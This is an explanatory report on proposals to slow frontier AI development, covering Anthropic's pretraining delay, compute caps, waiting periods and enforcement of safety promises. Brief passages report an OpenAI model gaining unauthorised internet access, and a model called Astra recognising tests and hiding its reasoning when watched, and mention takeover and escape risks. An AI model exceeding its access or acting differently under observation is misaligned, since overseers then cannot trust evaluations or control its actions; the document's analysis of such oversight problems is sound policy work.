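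Rivals also read what a company tells its investors. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, Mowshowitz reviewed the prospectus that Anthropic filed in October 2026 before selling shares to the public. He found that, apart from letting in outside evaluators, the company treats pacing as something the whole industry must do together. He also found that its core business plan is to use AI to improve AI, and that it expects to lose to its rivals if it fails at this. A rival deciding whether Anthropic would hold back has to weigh the prospectus against Amodei's essays.

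### China

The AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts AI development, makes the strongest case for pausing as a message to China. Its response to Amodei's November essay, *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (Lifland, 2026), argues that the best course is to pause AI research and development as soon as possible. This would buy time and "signal seriousness to China" before an attempt to negotiate an international slowdown. If the talks failed and the Chinese government seemed determined to race regardless, development would resume as slowly as possible without losing to China.

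The group thinks making the risk very small would take many years of slowdown. The American lead is much shorter than that, so a pause without a deal could not last long enough. Its main value would be to make a deal more likely. But the proposal is for far more than one company to pause, and Chinese officials might learn little about American intentions if Anthropic paused while OpenAI and Google carried on.

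Amodei's first pacing essay, in September, drew hostile reactions from China. The state-backed Global Times called it a "Cold War playbook" aimed at curbing China's AI development, according to The Straits Times' *China's Global Times blasts Anthropic's calls to slow AI* (2026). The foreign ministry called Amodei's warning fearmongering, according to The News International's *China hits back at Anthropic CEO's AI slowdown call* (2026). The ministry was objecting to the essay's call for continued restrictions on sales of advanced chips to China.

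These readers had a reasonable basis for suspicion. In the same essay, as Qian quotes it, Amodei wanted democracies to keep their lead over autocracies "as large as possible". Someone who feared AI and someone who only wanted America to win could both have written that. Publishing an essay also requires little sacrifice, so it doesn't help readers tell them apart. A pause would be more informative because someone who only wanted America to win would not want American companies to stop.

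Even a pause might signal less than it appears to. ChinaTalk suggests that if American companies held their models back for an extra six months, Chinese companies would lose about six months of new models to learn from, and the relative positions might hardly change. Slowing down would therefore be safer for the United States but also less of a sacrifice, and Chinese officials can work this out.

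Attitudes also did not soften much after Anthropic and OpenAI reported slowing down. Xataka's *Anthropic y OpenAI dicen haber levantado el pie del acelerador*, relaying the South China Morning Post, describes a forum in Hong Kong where Chinese experts questioned the slowdown. Gao Wen, who sits on a national advisory committee on AI, argued that development comes first. He would restrict only systems that could exceed their design or change their own goals. Another speaker, Gong Ke, wanted the pace to depend on evidence and the market, with strict safety rules like those for civil aviation. Experts with these views might agree to specific safety measures even if they were not persuaded to pause.

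Some people who dislike the AI race also distrust Anthropic. Zhang (2026), in *How Chinese AI Radicalizes*, translates a blog post by Liu Shengyu, a researcher at the Chinese company DeepSeek, who expects AI to match him in his speciality within a year. Liu writes that slowing his work would achieve nothing because other companies would build the same models anyway. A player in a stag hunt reasons the same way when he expects nobody else to cooperate, so a believable pause elsewhere ought to appeal to Liu. But he especially doesn't want Anthropic to control the most advanced AI, so he might not trust a pause by Anthropic.

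### Staff and recruits

Employees can check whether a pause is real much better than outsiders. They know whether the training run was ready to start, what the chips are being used for and whether colleagues have moved to safety work. A sham pause might impress journalists but could make the company's own researchers more cynical.

Many employees own shares, so they also bear part of the cost. Some staff and early investors in Anthropic will be free to sell from 15 December 2026, when restrictions end on up to 303 million shares, according to Mint's *Anthropic shares jump 10%, extend winning run to 6th day*. An expensive pause would therefore show employees that managers were willing to put safety ahead of staff wealth as well as their own.

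Amodei's use of recruits to carry the message to other companies works only if the recruits give their real reasons for choosing Anthropic. Mowshowitz worries that candidates may praise a safety practice to seem a good fit for Anthropic, and that rivals may then overestimate how much the practice matters to recruits. Candidates can praise a practice without giving anything up, so turning down a higher salary elsewhere would be better evidence, and a rival that had made the higher offer would know about it.

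### Anthropic's six-week delay

On 30 November 2026, Amodei announced that Anthropic had put off pretraining its next frontier model from November to January, a delay of at least six weeks. The company wanted time to better protect its model weights and improve the model's alignment, meaning how well its behaviour fits human intentions. Rojas (2026) notes in *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January* that the models already on sale would stay available. According to an Associated Press report carried by WPXI, no particular security incident prompted the decision, and Anthropic will extend the delay if it isn't satisfied with its progress by January.

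According to UA.News, Amodei acknowledged that the smaller research projects still under way would make up for only part of the lost time. Mynavi News' *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期 CEOが規制の5原則を提唱* (2026) reports that, alongside the delay, Anthropic began to require tightly restricted computing clusters for its most sensitive models and was reviewing the data and exercises it trains models on.

Amodei presented these voluntary steps as "a demonstration of our belief" in the principles he wants Congress to turn into law, so he meant them as a signal. Governments could learn something about Anthropic's standards from the delay, but he stressed that no incident had prompted it, so it was not a warning that the company had found a new danger.

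The delay is informative only if it was expensive enough, and there are good reasons to think it cost Anthropic something. More than 80 per cent of Anthropic's revenue in the previous quarter came from models less than six months old, according to Yeni Şafak's *Anthropic IPO faces commoditization risks*, so the company could lose a lot if its next model is late. The company also warned investors in its prospectus that safety measures could slow its progress compared with less constrained rivals.

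By contrast, the AI Futures Project's model suggests that the six-week delay will push back dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days, though Lifland thinks this is slightly too low. A likely reason is that research continues during the delay, so the training run can use better methods when it starts.

A signal doesn't have to do any direct good, just as education in Spence's example doesn't have to make anyone a better worker. But if the delay holds back capabilities so little, Anthropic probably isn't giving up much technical progress. Its commercial loss could still be larger, because a product can reach customers weeks late even if the research is only days behind.

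A company that didn't take safety seriously would also have wanted some of what the delay achieved. NDTV's *Anthropic Halts AI Training Over Security Concerns Ahead Of IPO* reports that the October prospectus already mentioned a delay of more than a month, apparently the same one, to guard against theft of model weights and intellectual property. Any company worth more than a trillion dollars has a commercial reason to stop thieves from copying its main product. The alignment work and the transfer of staff to safety teams are better evidence that the company takes safety seriously, though a model that follows instructions more reliably also sells better.

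There is less doubt that a delay took place. Tech Trenches complains that no outsider can check the dates, but believes Anthropic did delay something, because a false statement in a prospectus carries legal risk. Anthropic has also begun to let in outside evaluators, who could in principle confirm when the training run was due and when it began.

Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, published their own essay within hours. Lotz reports that they proposed common safety standards for increasingly powerful models and evolving limits on how intelligent AI systems may become. They did not announce a matching delay. OpenAI had already halted some training in September, but it did so because one of its models had gained unauthorised access to the internet, not in response to Anthropic's signal.

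On this evidence, the delay is more like the example's short delay than its long pause. It would be more informative if Anthropic extended it in January while a rival was releasing better models, because an unserious company would then have a much stronger reason to start training.

### What the share price can show

Anthropic's shares rose $14.57, or 15.9 per cent, to close at $106.45 on the day of the announcement. Too much else happened at the same time to conclude from the rise that investors thought the delay cost nothing, or even that it was good for business.

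MSCI, which compiles stock market indexes, was about to add Anthropic to its global indexes, so funds that copy them had to buy the shares. EconoTimes' *ANT Climbs as MSCI's Dec. 1 Anthropic Addition Approaches* (2026) reports that the price was up more than 3 per cent before the market opened on Monday, after rising about 11 per cent on the previous trading day. 中财网's *AI安全框架与MSCI纳入提振Anthropic股价* (2026), a Chinese market report, also credits bargain hunters, who had bought after the price fell below $83, and new recommendations from several investment banks. MarketWatch's *Anthropic's stock keeps rising* (2026) reports that another bank issued a recommendation to buy that week.

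In the essay, Amodei also described how Claude had helped Anthropic replace outside software with its own, and Mynavi News reports that shares in the software companies Salesforce, Adobe and Workday fell during the day. That passage could have made Anthropic look more valuable. Investors could also have read about a delay in the prospectus five weeks earlier, so they may have learned little from the essay except how long the delay would last and that it might be extended.

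The likely cost of the delay is also too small to detect on a day when the share price rose by more than $14, in only the stock's seventh day of trading. Mowshowitz reports that Anthropic's third-quarter revenue was $16.8 billion, so six weeks of revenue is about $7.8 billion. Mint reports that the company was worth close to $2 trillion at $111.53 a share, which implies roughly 18 billion shares. Even if the delay wiped out all six weeks of revenue, the loss would be a little over 40 cents a share.

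The share price is evidence that investors did not expect the delay to cost the company a great deal. If they had thought it destroyed a tenth of the company's value, other news would have had to raise the price by about 29 per cent to reach the same level. That is possible, since the shares were so volatile that week, but unlikely.

Suppose, though, that the announcement did raise the share price because investors liked seeing a careful company. Shareholders would then have gained more from Anthropic's looking careful than they lost from the delay. A company that cared only about its share price would have had good reason to make the same announcement, so the delay would be weaker evidence to outsiders that Anthropic is serious.

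## Simple rules against expert judgement

Anthropic's delay was hard to judge partly because the company decides when it has made enough progress to end the delay. If it had promised to start no training run above a stated size before 1 March, an auditor could have checked the promise without relying on anyone's opinion. But the size and date of a training run are poor guides to whether the model is dangerous, and an expert who examined the model might do much better. The choice between a simple rule and expert judgement depends on how often each is wrong, how serious the mistakes are, and whether anyone else can tell if the company complied.

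### Simple is not the same as strict

A limit on the size of training runs is equally simple however high it is set. A limit at a hundredth of the size of today's largest runs would stop every leading company, while one at a hundred times their size would stop nobody for years. A critic who thinks such a rule stops too much work may only want a higher limit, but one who thinks it stops the wrong work needs a more detailed rule or an expert.

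People also confuse simplicity with deciding in advance. Kaplow (1992), in *Rules Versus Standards*, calls a legal command a rule if lawmakers settle its content before people act, and a standard if a court or other adjudicator settles it afterwards. A speed limit of 55 miles an hour is a rule, while a ban on driving at an unreasonable speed is a standard, because a driver learns exactly what it forbids only when a judge decides the case. Either kind can be simple or detailed, and Kaplow (2012), in *General Characteristics of Rules*, organises the subject around this distinction. The examples in the table apply the distinction to AI.

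| | Settled before the company acts | Settled afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Simple | No training run above a stated size | No training run that a reviewer finds too risky |
| Detailed | Separate size limits for each type of model, data and safeguard | A reviewer weighs thirty listed factors |

Kaplow points out that critics of rules usually compare a simple rule with a complex standard. They often complain that rules stop some harmless conduct and miss some harmful conduct, while standards can fit each case. But a sufficiently detailed rule could permit and forbid the same conduct as a wise judge would, if someone knew enough to write it in advance. Nobody knows enough to do that for AI, so the available rules are crude.

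Rules and standards also put the costs on different people. Whoever writes a rule has to investigate the danger beforehand. Under a standard, each company pays advisers to guess what the adjudicator will decide, and the adjudicator then works out the answer for each case. Suppose a rule costs 100 to write and 1 per decision to apply, while a standard costs 10 to write and 10 per decision. The rule is cheaper if there are more than ten decisions. Kaplow therefore favours rules for conduct that happens often.

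Only a few companies train the most capable models, and none trains many a year. A rule would therefore cover few cases, which favours standards because a rule takes more work to write. But Kaplow adds that people are more likely to obey a command if they can easily find out what it requires. A standard that a court applies after a catastrophe also comes too late for the victims. Most proposals for judging AI models therefore put the decision after a company has built a model and before the model is used. By then the company has spent the money and has a strong reason to argue for using the model.

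### What an outsider can check

To measure the computation used in a training run, an auditor multiplies the number of chips by their speed, the share of that speed the company achieved and the length of the run. A run on 100,000 chips, each capable of 10¹⁵ operations a second, working at 40 per cent of full speed for 90 days, performs about 3 × 10²⁶ operations. Two auditors with the same records should get the same answer. A company could falsify the records, but it would also have to hide chips and electricity bills.

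Two honest auditors could disagree about whether a company has kept a promise to take "no unacceptable risk". They could read the same test results and put the chance of a disaster at 1 per cent and 10 per cent, or agree on 1 per cent and disagree about whether that is acceptable. If the company goes ahead and nothing happens, that doesn't prove either auditor wrong. A disaster wouldn't settle the matter either, since a 1 per cent risk sometimes comes true.

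Arms control has long relied on limits that outsiders can observe. The New Indian Express' *Who gets to set AI's speed?* notes that the 1963 test ban treaty prohibited nuclear tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water but allowed them underground, where other countries could not detect them from a distance. Later treaties capped missiles, which satellites could count. But the article argues that nobody can count a rate of self-improvement, and that a data centre where an AI is training its successor looks the same from outside as one where an AI is answering questions about recipes.

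Outsiders therefore need access to a company's records even to enforce a simple limit on computing power. According to Lifland (2026), in *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool*, they have to confirm both that the computing they can see is doing what the company claims and that there is no other computing they can't see. A company that wanted to cheat could mislabel its work or move it to hidden chips.

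A company could also obey the wording of a rule and defeat its purpose. Under a limit on the size of each training run, it could train several models just below the limit and combine them, or find methods that get more ability from the same computing power. Lifland warns that if a rule only delays training runs, software improvements pile up unused. The company may then advance suddenly when the runs resume, and in the meantime someone could steal the improvements. A limit on the size of training runs would also stop a large but harmless model, such as one that only forecasts the weather.

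### One hundred decisions

Suppose a company must decide whether to go ahead with each of 100 projects, 20 of which are dangerous. The table compares a simple rule with the judgement of one group of experts, both on a calm day and under commercial pressure. All the numbers are invented. A needless stop counts as a loss of 1, and a missed danger as a loss of c.

| | Dangers missed | Safe projects stopped | Total cost | If c = 5 | If c = 10 |
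|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simple rule | 2 | 24 | 24 + 2c | 34 | 44 |
| Calm judgement | 4 | 8 | 8 + 4c | 28 | 48 |
| Judgement under pressure | 12 | 4 | 4 + 12c | 64 | 124 |

The rule stops three times as many safe projects as the calm experts do, 16 more in all, but it misses two fewer dangers. If one missed danger is as bad as c needless stops, the rule is better than calm judgement when c is above 8, so it is better at 10 but not at 5. Judgement under pressure does much worse than either, and the rule beats it whenever c is above 2.

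A company can't choose calm judgement in advance, because it doesn't know what pressure its managers will be under. If a missed danger counts as a loss of 5 and there is a chance q that the managers will be under pressure, the average loss is 28 + 36q with judgement and 34 with the rule. The rule therefore does better when q is above one in six. A company could be right to adopt the rule even if it believes its experts would do better on most days.

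Someone who prefers judgement can dispute the error rates, which no one has measured for real AI companies. A cruder rule that stopped 60 safe projects would produce a total loss of 70 when c is 5, more than even the pressured managers would produce. The example also treats every missed danger as equally bad. If experts miss small dangers but reliably catch the worst ones, counting their mistakes makes them look worse than they are.

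### Formulas against experts

Psychologists have compared simple formulas with experts for decades. The largest synthesis of the early work, *Clinical Versus Mechanical Prediction* (Grove, Zald and colleagues, 2000), covers 136 studies in which professionals and a formula predicted the same outcomes, mostly in health and human behaviour. These outcomes included medical diagnoses, success at college and whether offenders would commit new crimes. A "mechanical" prediction combines information by a fixed procedure, so anyone who enters the same facts gets the same prediction.

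On average, the mechanical predictions were about 10 per cent more accurate than the professionals'. Depending on the method of analysis, the mechanical predictions were substantially more accurate in 33 to 47 per cent of the studies, and the professionals' were in 6 to 16 per cent. In the rest, accuracy was about equal. More experienced professionals did no better against the formulas, and professionals did relatively worse when they had interviewed the people concerned.

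A 10 per cent advantage is modest, and experts often matched the formula. But a formula is usually cheaper, and its standards don't loosen when its owner needs money. The studies compared accuracy under ordinary working conditions, so they may understate how much a fixed procedure would help people with billions of dollars at stake.

These studies give less support to a limit on computing power than they may seem to. In most of them, the formula used much the same information as the professional but combined it more consistently, whereas a limit on computing power uses only one number. A closer equivalent would be for a company to run twenty tests on a model, with the weight of each test fixed in advance, and use the total to decide whether to pause.

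### The broken leg

The psychologist Paul Meehl started this debate with his 1954 book *Clinical Versus Statistical Prediction*, and he also gave the best-known reason for overriding a formula. Suppose an equation based on a professor's age, speciality and personality gives a 90 per cent chance that he will go to the cinema tonight. Then his doctor reports that he has just broken his leg. Any sensible person would override the equation, which has no term for broken legs because they are so rare.

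The override is right because the new fact is easy to confirm and almost settles the question. People who are free to override a formula tend to do so for much weaker reasons. In *Clinical Versus Actuarial Judgment* (1989), Robyn Dawes, David Faust and Meehl concluded from studies of such overrides that clinicians find too many exceptions, and so reverse more correct predictions than wrong ones. Almost every case has some unusual detail that seems important to someone who knows the case well. Professionals also often don't find out how their predictions turned out, so they don't learn which details mattered.

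In the 100 decisions, the simple rule stops 42 projects, of which 18 (43 per cent) are dangerous. If missing a dangerous project is 10 times as bad as stopping a safe one, letting a stopped project go ahead is worthwhile only when its chance of being dangerous is below 1 in 11. A new fact therefore justifies overriding the rule only if it is more than 7.5 times as likely to turn up for a safe project as for a dangerous one.

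Proof that the test equipment was faulty might be strong enough to justify overriding a promise to pause. A manager's impression that the model behaves well probably isn't, because a dangerous model may also behave well while people are watching. According to 80,000 Hours' *Why Silicon Valley can't slow down AI on its own* (2026), researchers testing OpenAI's Astra found that about half the time it could tell it was being tested. It also wrote out much less of its reasoning when told that someone was reading it. The testers told OpenAI that they could not determine whether the model was safe, and the company released it.

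A manager who overrides a rule and sees no disaster may also become too confident. If one dangerous release in twenty leads to a disaster, a manager who approves ten dangerous models still has about a 60 per cent chance of seeing no disaster.

### Decisions without precedent

It is uncertain how far these findings apply to decisions about a new kind of AI model. Grove and colleagues reviewed formulas for predicting events that happen often. Researchers could usually fit these formulas to the outcomes of hundreds of past patients or students. No one has a record of past AI catastrophes from which to calculate how dangerous a training run of a given size is.

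Daniel Kahneman and Gary Klein had long disagreed about how far to trust intuition, but in *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise* (2009) they agreed that people develop reliable intuitions only where there are regular patterns and they get enough feedback to learn them. Firefighters and chess players have learned under these conditions, but a manager deciding whether a model could escape human control has not, however much he knows about AI.

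A rule may not need much data to be useful. In *The Robust Beauty of Improper Linear Models* (1979), Dawes showed that formulas often predict well even if they give every factor the same weight instead of using weights fitted to past cases. But whoever writes the formula still has to know which factors matter and whether each one raises or lowers the prediction. For AI, computing power is a reasonable guess, since more of it has generally produced more capable models, and most of the dangers require capable models.

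Patients don't usually try to get a particular score from a formula, but an AI company whose income depends on a limit will look for ways around it, which may make the limit a worse guide. Experts can notice evasion that a fixed rule would miss, but they can also be misled or persuaded.

The research gives good reason to distrust experts who claim to be better than a rule because this case is special, though it does not establish that a crude rule would beat experts on an unprecedented decision. Many of an AI company's decisions are less unusual than they appear, because it runs similar tests on each new model. The company could record its experts' predictions to learn how often they were wrong.

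### Capping research or reviewing safety cases

Current proposals to slow AI divide along these lines. In *Putting Pacing Into Practice*, Leicht (2026) complains that pacing is easy to endorse but that each mechanism for it is much harder to defend. One mechanism relies on safety cases, which are structured arguments that a particular system is safe enough for a particular use. Before deploying a model, a company would have to convince outside auditors that the model will not do harm or escape control. If the auditors were not convinced, the company would halt development until it had dealt with their concerns.

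This is a standard in Kaplow's sense. Westover (2026) argues against relying on it in *Safety-case-based pacing is not the right way to pace right now*, because nobody yet knows how to make a compelling case that a model capable of serious harm is safe. Auditors would have to use unprincipled judgement, under heavy pressure to let work continue. Westover expects companies to carry on dangerously "but now with a stamp of approval".

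Some risks would remain even with better auditors. Westover argues that even if a magic box could always tell correctly whether deploying a model would cause direct harm, it would be a mistake to slow down only when the box predicted harm. Thieves could steal the methods for a dangerous model before anyone deployed it. A company that waits until it is near the danger may also stop too late, because slowing down may prove harder than it expected. And if a company may continue only when its model behaves well in tests, it has a reason to avoid tests in which the model might behave badly.

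Westover would begin with cruder measures, such as limiting companies' spending on computing for AI research, perhaps to 10 per cent of its level at the end of 2026, or to zero. *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Larsen and Dean, 2026) sets out a similar cap in more detail. A company would log every job on its chips, classify each one by whether it helps make AI more capable, and publish the totals after an independent auditor had checked them. In the paper's example, a company cuts the share of its computing power used for capabilities research from 64 to 19 per cent, and the share that serves customers rises from 19 to 51 per cent.

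Their rough estimate is that a 15 per cent cap from January 2027 would delay the intelligence explosion, the period in which AI rapidly improves itself, by a year. They think a year is probably not enough to prevent an AI takeover, and would use the time to put a more lasting policy in place.

The cap is simple to state, but someone still has to decide what counts as research on capabilities. Larsen and Dean include anything that makes AI more capable, even if it also makes AI safer, and admit that they can't give a crisp definition. A company might label a project "safety" because it makes a model follow instructions more reliably, although customers would pay more for that model. Auditors would therefore still have to use judgement, but judging what a job is for is easier than judging whether an unfamiliar model might cause a catastrophe.

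According to Mowshowitz in *AI #196*, OpenAI published figures on how the perplexity of its models in pretraining has improved and proposed using them as another measure of the pace of progress. Perplexity falls as a model gets better at predicting text, so a rule could limit how fast it falls. Such a rule would not account for abilities that models gain from later training.

Defenders of safety cases can answer that a cap doesn't depend on how dangerous a company's models are. It restricts careful and reckless companies equally, and neither can earn more freedom by making its models safer. The AI Futures Project, which published both Westover's article and the cap proposal, accepts much of this. Its *How to pace the US frontier* calls a well-run risk-based system ideal, because companies would have a reason to choose safer methods even if those methods were ten times less efficient. But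 the project objects that subjective assessments are more vulnerable to a malicious or incompetent government.

Amodei wants governments to be able to block both releases and internal training that pose "an unacceptable risk to the public", with a defined procedure to prevent arbitrary decisions. Lifland thinks disputes over such decisions are unavoidable because risk assessment is so immature. He still supports giving governments this power, since he trusts companies even less to weigh the dangers of their own work. Mowshowitz worries that a company determined to game the required risk reports could easily do so.

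A cap on computing power or automated research might also shrink the American lead over China. ChinaTalk expects it to use up some of that lead but probably not all of it, partly because each step in capability takes several times as much computing power as the one before. If each step takes ten times as much, a company that gives up three-quarters of its research computing power falls back by only about 0.6 of a step.

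The two approaches could be combined, with a cap limiting the overall pace while auditors examine individual models. Safety would then not depend entirely on either a sound safety case or a well-chosen number. For a company writing its own promise today, the cap has the practical advantage that an auditor could report a breach without first winning an argument about risk.

### A wait before each model helps build the next

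A waiting period is simpler still. Under Anthropic's 14-day wait, the company may not use a new frontier model to help develop more capable ones. Amodei proposes that the law require a wait of 60 to 90 days at first and let a qualified agency lengthen it substantially. The Straits Times reports that Anthropic may lengthen its own wait over time.

The wait applies to every new model, so the delays add up. In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, Häggström (2026) assumes that six more generations of Claude remain before Anthropic could no longer stop its AI. If all progress halted during each wait, a 14-day wait would gain the world 6 × 14 = 84 days in total. Häggström considers this hopelessly little, and thinks a company on course to destroy the world should stop whether or not its rivals do.

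Progress would continue during a wait, however, because researchers could keep using the previous model. If they worked at 80 per cent of the speed they would reach with the new one, a 60-day wait would set progress back by 12 days, and six such waits would set it back by 72 days instead of 360. The Straits Times reports that METR found Anthropic's models were improving nearly twice as fast with AI's help. At that rate, even a company that used no AI for 60 days would lose slightly less than 30 days of progress. The loss would grow if each new model sped up research much more than the last.

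The estimates in the table all come from the AI Futures Project's model of AI progress, so their rough agreement is not independent confirmation. Gould and Bostock (2026) ran that model for superintelligence in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, and Lifland reports medians for two earlier milestones.

| Wait | Milestone | Estimated delay | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14 days | AI fully automates AI research | About 2 weeks | Lifland |
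| 14 days | AI can do nearly all white-collar work | About 4 weeks | Lifland |
| 14 days | Superintelligence | 37 days | Gould and Bostock |
| 60–90 days | AI fully automates AI research | About 2 months | Lifland |
| 60–90 days | AI can do nearly all white-collar work | 3.5 to 5 months | Lifland |
| 60 days | Superintelligence | 126 days | Gould and Bostock |

Lifland's figures for the longer wait are based on assumptions he calls generous: that companies start in January 2027 and apply it to every small improvement. Gould and Bostock point out that Amodei's current proposals would not gain the extra year or two he hoped for. Anthropic's 14-day wait still has more effect in these estimates than its six-week delay to pretraining, and Lifland sees some value in practising the technique. Westover would prefer a six-month wait.

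*Delaying Internal Deployments Until After X Days of Safety Testing* (annawang, 2026) proposes a one-sentence rule that no version of a model may be used internally, except for safety testing, until a set number of days after the company files that version's hash with an auditor. Even this rule needs definitions. A hash is a short fingerprint of the model's exact weights, so the company can't later substitute another version. The wait would start at 10 days and might rise to 90.

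The proposal then gets more complicated. To stop a company from avoiding the wait through a series of small upgrades, annawang compares each version with the last one that completed a wait. Someone has to judge whether the new version is "substantially more capable". In an emergency, the auditor, but not the company, could allow the early release of one named version to deal with a specific incident, such as a harmful model already causing damage. That exception resembles Meehl's broken leg because it requires a rare and visible fact.

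Inspectors also need to know what the new model is doing during the wait. Lifland notes that a company could sell access to the model and then bring back research it had done outside the company, or use a rival's newer model. Inspectors can easily check the date, but to check the ban they need much the same records as for a cap on computing power.

### The biological-weapons threshold

The trigger for Anthropic's ASL-3 safeguards was much harder to check than a date. More than nine months after turning the safeguards on as a precaution, Anthropic still did not know whether its models could substantially help a novice make a biological weapon.

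Suppose a company sets the limit at doubling a novice's chance of success, and in a trial, novices with the model do 1.6 times as well as those without it. Because the trial is small, the true figure could be anywhere from 0.9 to 2.9. The company has to stop if it promised to do so unless it could show that the figure is below 2, but it may carry on if it promised to stop only if it could show that the figure is above 2. Raising the limit to 2.5 wouldn't change either result, so what the company has promised to do when it doesn't know matters more than the exact limit. Halving the uncertainty would take about four times as many participants, and the company would probably have a newer model by the time they finished.

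In 2025 Anthropic's policy required it to act if in doubt. The safeguards were nearly ready, so acting meant only doing some engineering work and blocking some requests from harmless customers. If the policy had called for a pause, the same doubt could have kept the company waiting for nine months or more.

Anthropic has promised to keep its ASL-3 protections, so it no longer has to determine whether a model needs them before acting. A simpler rule could have achieved the same result in 2025 by requiring filters on every model above a certain size. This rule would have covered some models that didn't need filters, but an unnecessary filter is far less of a burden than an unnecessary pause, which may delay a company by months. A company can therefore accept a crude trigger more readily for filters than for a pause.

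## What makes a company's promise binding

A promise that a company can rewrite at will can still bind it, because the company can lose staff, customers or money by breaking or withdrawing the promise. If the loss would be large enough, the company will keep the promise. Critics of Anthropic, which withdrew its pause commitment by changing its own policy, said that such a promise commits a company to nothing, however clear its trigger is. They are right if the company would lose nothing by rewriting it.

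### The price of breaking a promise

A company that weighs only its own gains and losses will keep a promise when

chance that someone notices the breach × penalty if they do ≥ gain from the breach

Suppose a company would gain 6 points by releasing a model it had promised to hold back, but would lose 10 if anyone noticed. If the chance of being noticed is 70 per cent, the expected penalty is 7, which is more than the gain, so the company keeps its promise. If the chance is 50 per cent, the expected penalty is only 5, so the company breaks its promise and comes out 1 point ahead on average. With a penalty of 10, the promise holds only if the chance of being noticed is at least 60 per cent. At a 50 per cent chance, the penalty would have to be at least 12.

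The company could also withdraw the promise openly before releasing the model. Everyone would notice, but they would probably punish a withdrawal less than a secret breach. If the company loses 3 points by withdrawing and gains 6 from the release, it still comes out 3 ahead. Raising the penalty for a breach from 10 to 100 would not change this, because the company withdraws the promise instead of breaking it. The promise holds only if the company would lose at least 6 points either way. Karnofsky's year of work on Anthropic's rewrite shows that withdrawal took some effort, but one employee's year costs little compared with the revenue from a new model.

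A promise can also become less binding over time. As models become more valuable, a company gains more by releasing one early, so a penalty that was once large enough to deter it from breaking the promise may no longer be enough.

### Staff and customers

Staff can punish a company for breaking a promise by resigning, recruits by joining a rival, and customers by buying elsewhere. But customers are unlikely to enforce a promise to pause, because a company that breaks it gives them a better model sooner. Employees who own shares may lose money if their protest succeeds. The company can also limit the damage by explaining its reasons, or by loosening the promise in steps too small to prompt resignations.

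Employees are better placed to notice a breach than to punish one, and California protects some of those who report it. The state's law on advanced AI, SB 53 (reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025*, 2025), covers staff who assess or manage the risk of serious safety incidents. A company may not retaliate against them for telling the state's attorney general that it has broken the law, if they have good reason to believe it has. A large company breaks the law if it fails to follow its own safety framework. Large companies must also give these employees an anonymous way to report problems internally, with monthly updates on the investigation. Other employees have to rely on California's general whistleblower law.

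### Publishing every change

Outsiders can punish a change only if they know about it. In *Silent Revision*, Zhu (2026) measured how much a reader could learn about changes to safety frameworks from the companies' own accounts. Zhu collected the frameworks of 12 developers, with every changelog, marked-up copy and announcement. Zhu then compared 12 pairs of consecutive versions from the seven developers that had published more than one labelled version, and traced 710 commitments. Zhu counted a change as material if it altered, for instance, who had to act, what would trigger the action or how firm the obligation was.

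Four of the pairs came from Elon Musk's company xAI, which published no account of its changes. For the other eight, the companies' accounts did not fully identify 64 per cent of material changes. The accounts only hinted at about half of these, for example by saying that safeguard requirements had become less prescriptive. Even if such hints count as identifying a change, the accounts missed 30 per cent of material changes.

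Across all 12 pairs, 75 per cent of material changes to existing commitments weakened them, removed them or moved them to another document. The accounts did not fully identify 70 per cent of these changes, compared with 52 per cent of the changes that strengthened a commitment. If the 173 newly added commitments are also counted as material changes, the 75 per cent share falls to slightly under half.

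Google DeepMind had a threshold for AI that substantially accelerates research, and gave twice the 2020–2024 rate as an illustration. In the next version of its safety policy, the company compared progress only with "historical rates", while announcing that it had "sharpened" its capability levels. Anthropic published marked-up copies for five of the seven revisions to its own policy, but not for the largest, the February 2026 rewrite. Its account of that rewrite did not fully identify 58 of the 86 material changes.

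The exact percentages are uncertain. Claude models did the first round of coding and all the reliability checks, and Zhu was the only person who coded the changes. In one sample, the share of changes not fully identified was 58 per cent by Zhu's codes and 52 and 55 per cent by those of two other Claude models. Counting whole sections instead of single commitments also lowers the overall figure from 64 to 49 per cent. Zhu draws no conclusion about motive, since people who write a changelog may describe the themes they had in mind and overlook individual commitments that changed.

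Any reader can check a revision by comparing the old and new texts, as long as both remain available. Zhu found nine cases in which a company replaced a file without giving it a new address or version label, though only two involved material changes. Anthropic withdrew three earlier versions of a separate compliance document, so readers cannot check the document's published list of changes. Zhu wants the law to require companies to list every material change and its direction. That would make changes more likely to be noticed, but someone would still have to impose a penalty.

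### Outside evaluators

An outside evaluator can notice a breach that no published document would reveal, such as a training run that continued despite a test result that should have stopped it. But if the evaluator depends on the company for access or payment, the company can restrict what the evaluator sees or choose a more agreeable one next time.

The European Union's Code of Practice, a voluntary way for companies to comply with the EU's AI Act, offers some protection against this. The Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter* reproduces the relevant part. Companies that sign the Code agree to give enough independent evaluators free access to their most capable released models, including versions with the fewest safeguards. They may not retaliate against evaluators who follow the rules, and they normally may not delay publication of the findings by more than 30 business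 days. The Code exempts models that count as at least as safe as one the company has already assessed. But the evaluators examine models already on the market, so they might never notice that a company had broken a promise to stop training.

California legislators considered requiring independent audits from 2030, which would have been a stronger check. According to a State Assembly committee analysis, they removed this requirement from an earlier version of SB 53 to address opponents' concerns.

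### A board with no shares

The gain from breaking a promise to pause depends on who makes the decision. An executive with a large shareholding may make a fortune from releasing a model, while a director without shares gains much less. The post *Some thoughts on what would make me endorse an AGI lab* therefore proposes that a board, not the executives, should decide when to pause. Its members would own no shares, understand how AI could cause a catastrophe and have the technical skill to assess new models. The company would also tell all new employees that it expects to stop developing more capable AI at some point, and that their shares might then lose much of their value.

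The proposal removes one source of bias but leaves the decision to judgement. It does not require the company to declare in advance that it would stop if its rivals did, because where to stop depends on what researchers could still learn from larger models. In the game between companies A and B, such a board would make A's promise binding only if it were instructed to keep A's word.

Outsiders usually can't force such a board to act. Whoever appoints the members may be able to replace them, and the company may be able to change the rules that give them their power. The members may also depend on the executives for information about the models.

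### Contracts

A contract gives the other party the right to sue if the company breaks its promise. An AI company could agree to pay a university $5 billion if the company started a training run above a stated size before a fixed date. A judge could enforce this promise without deciding whether the model was dangerous.

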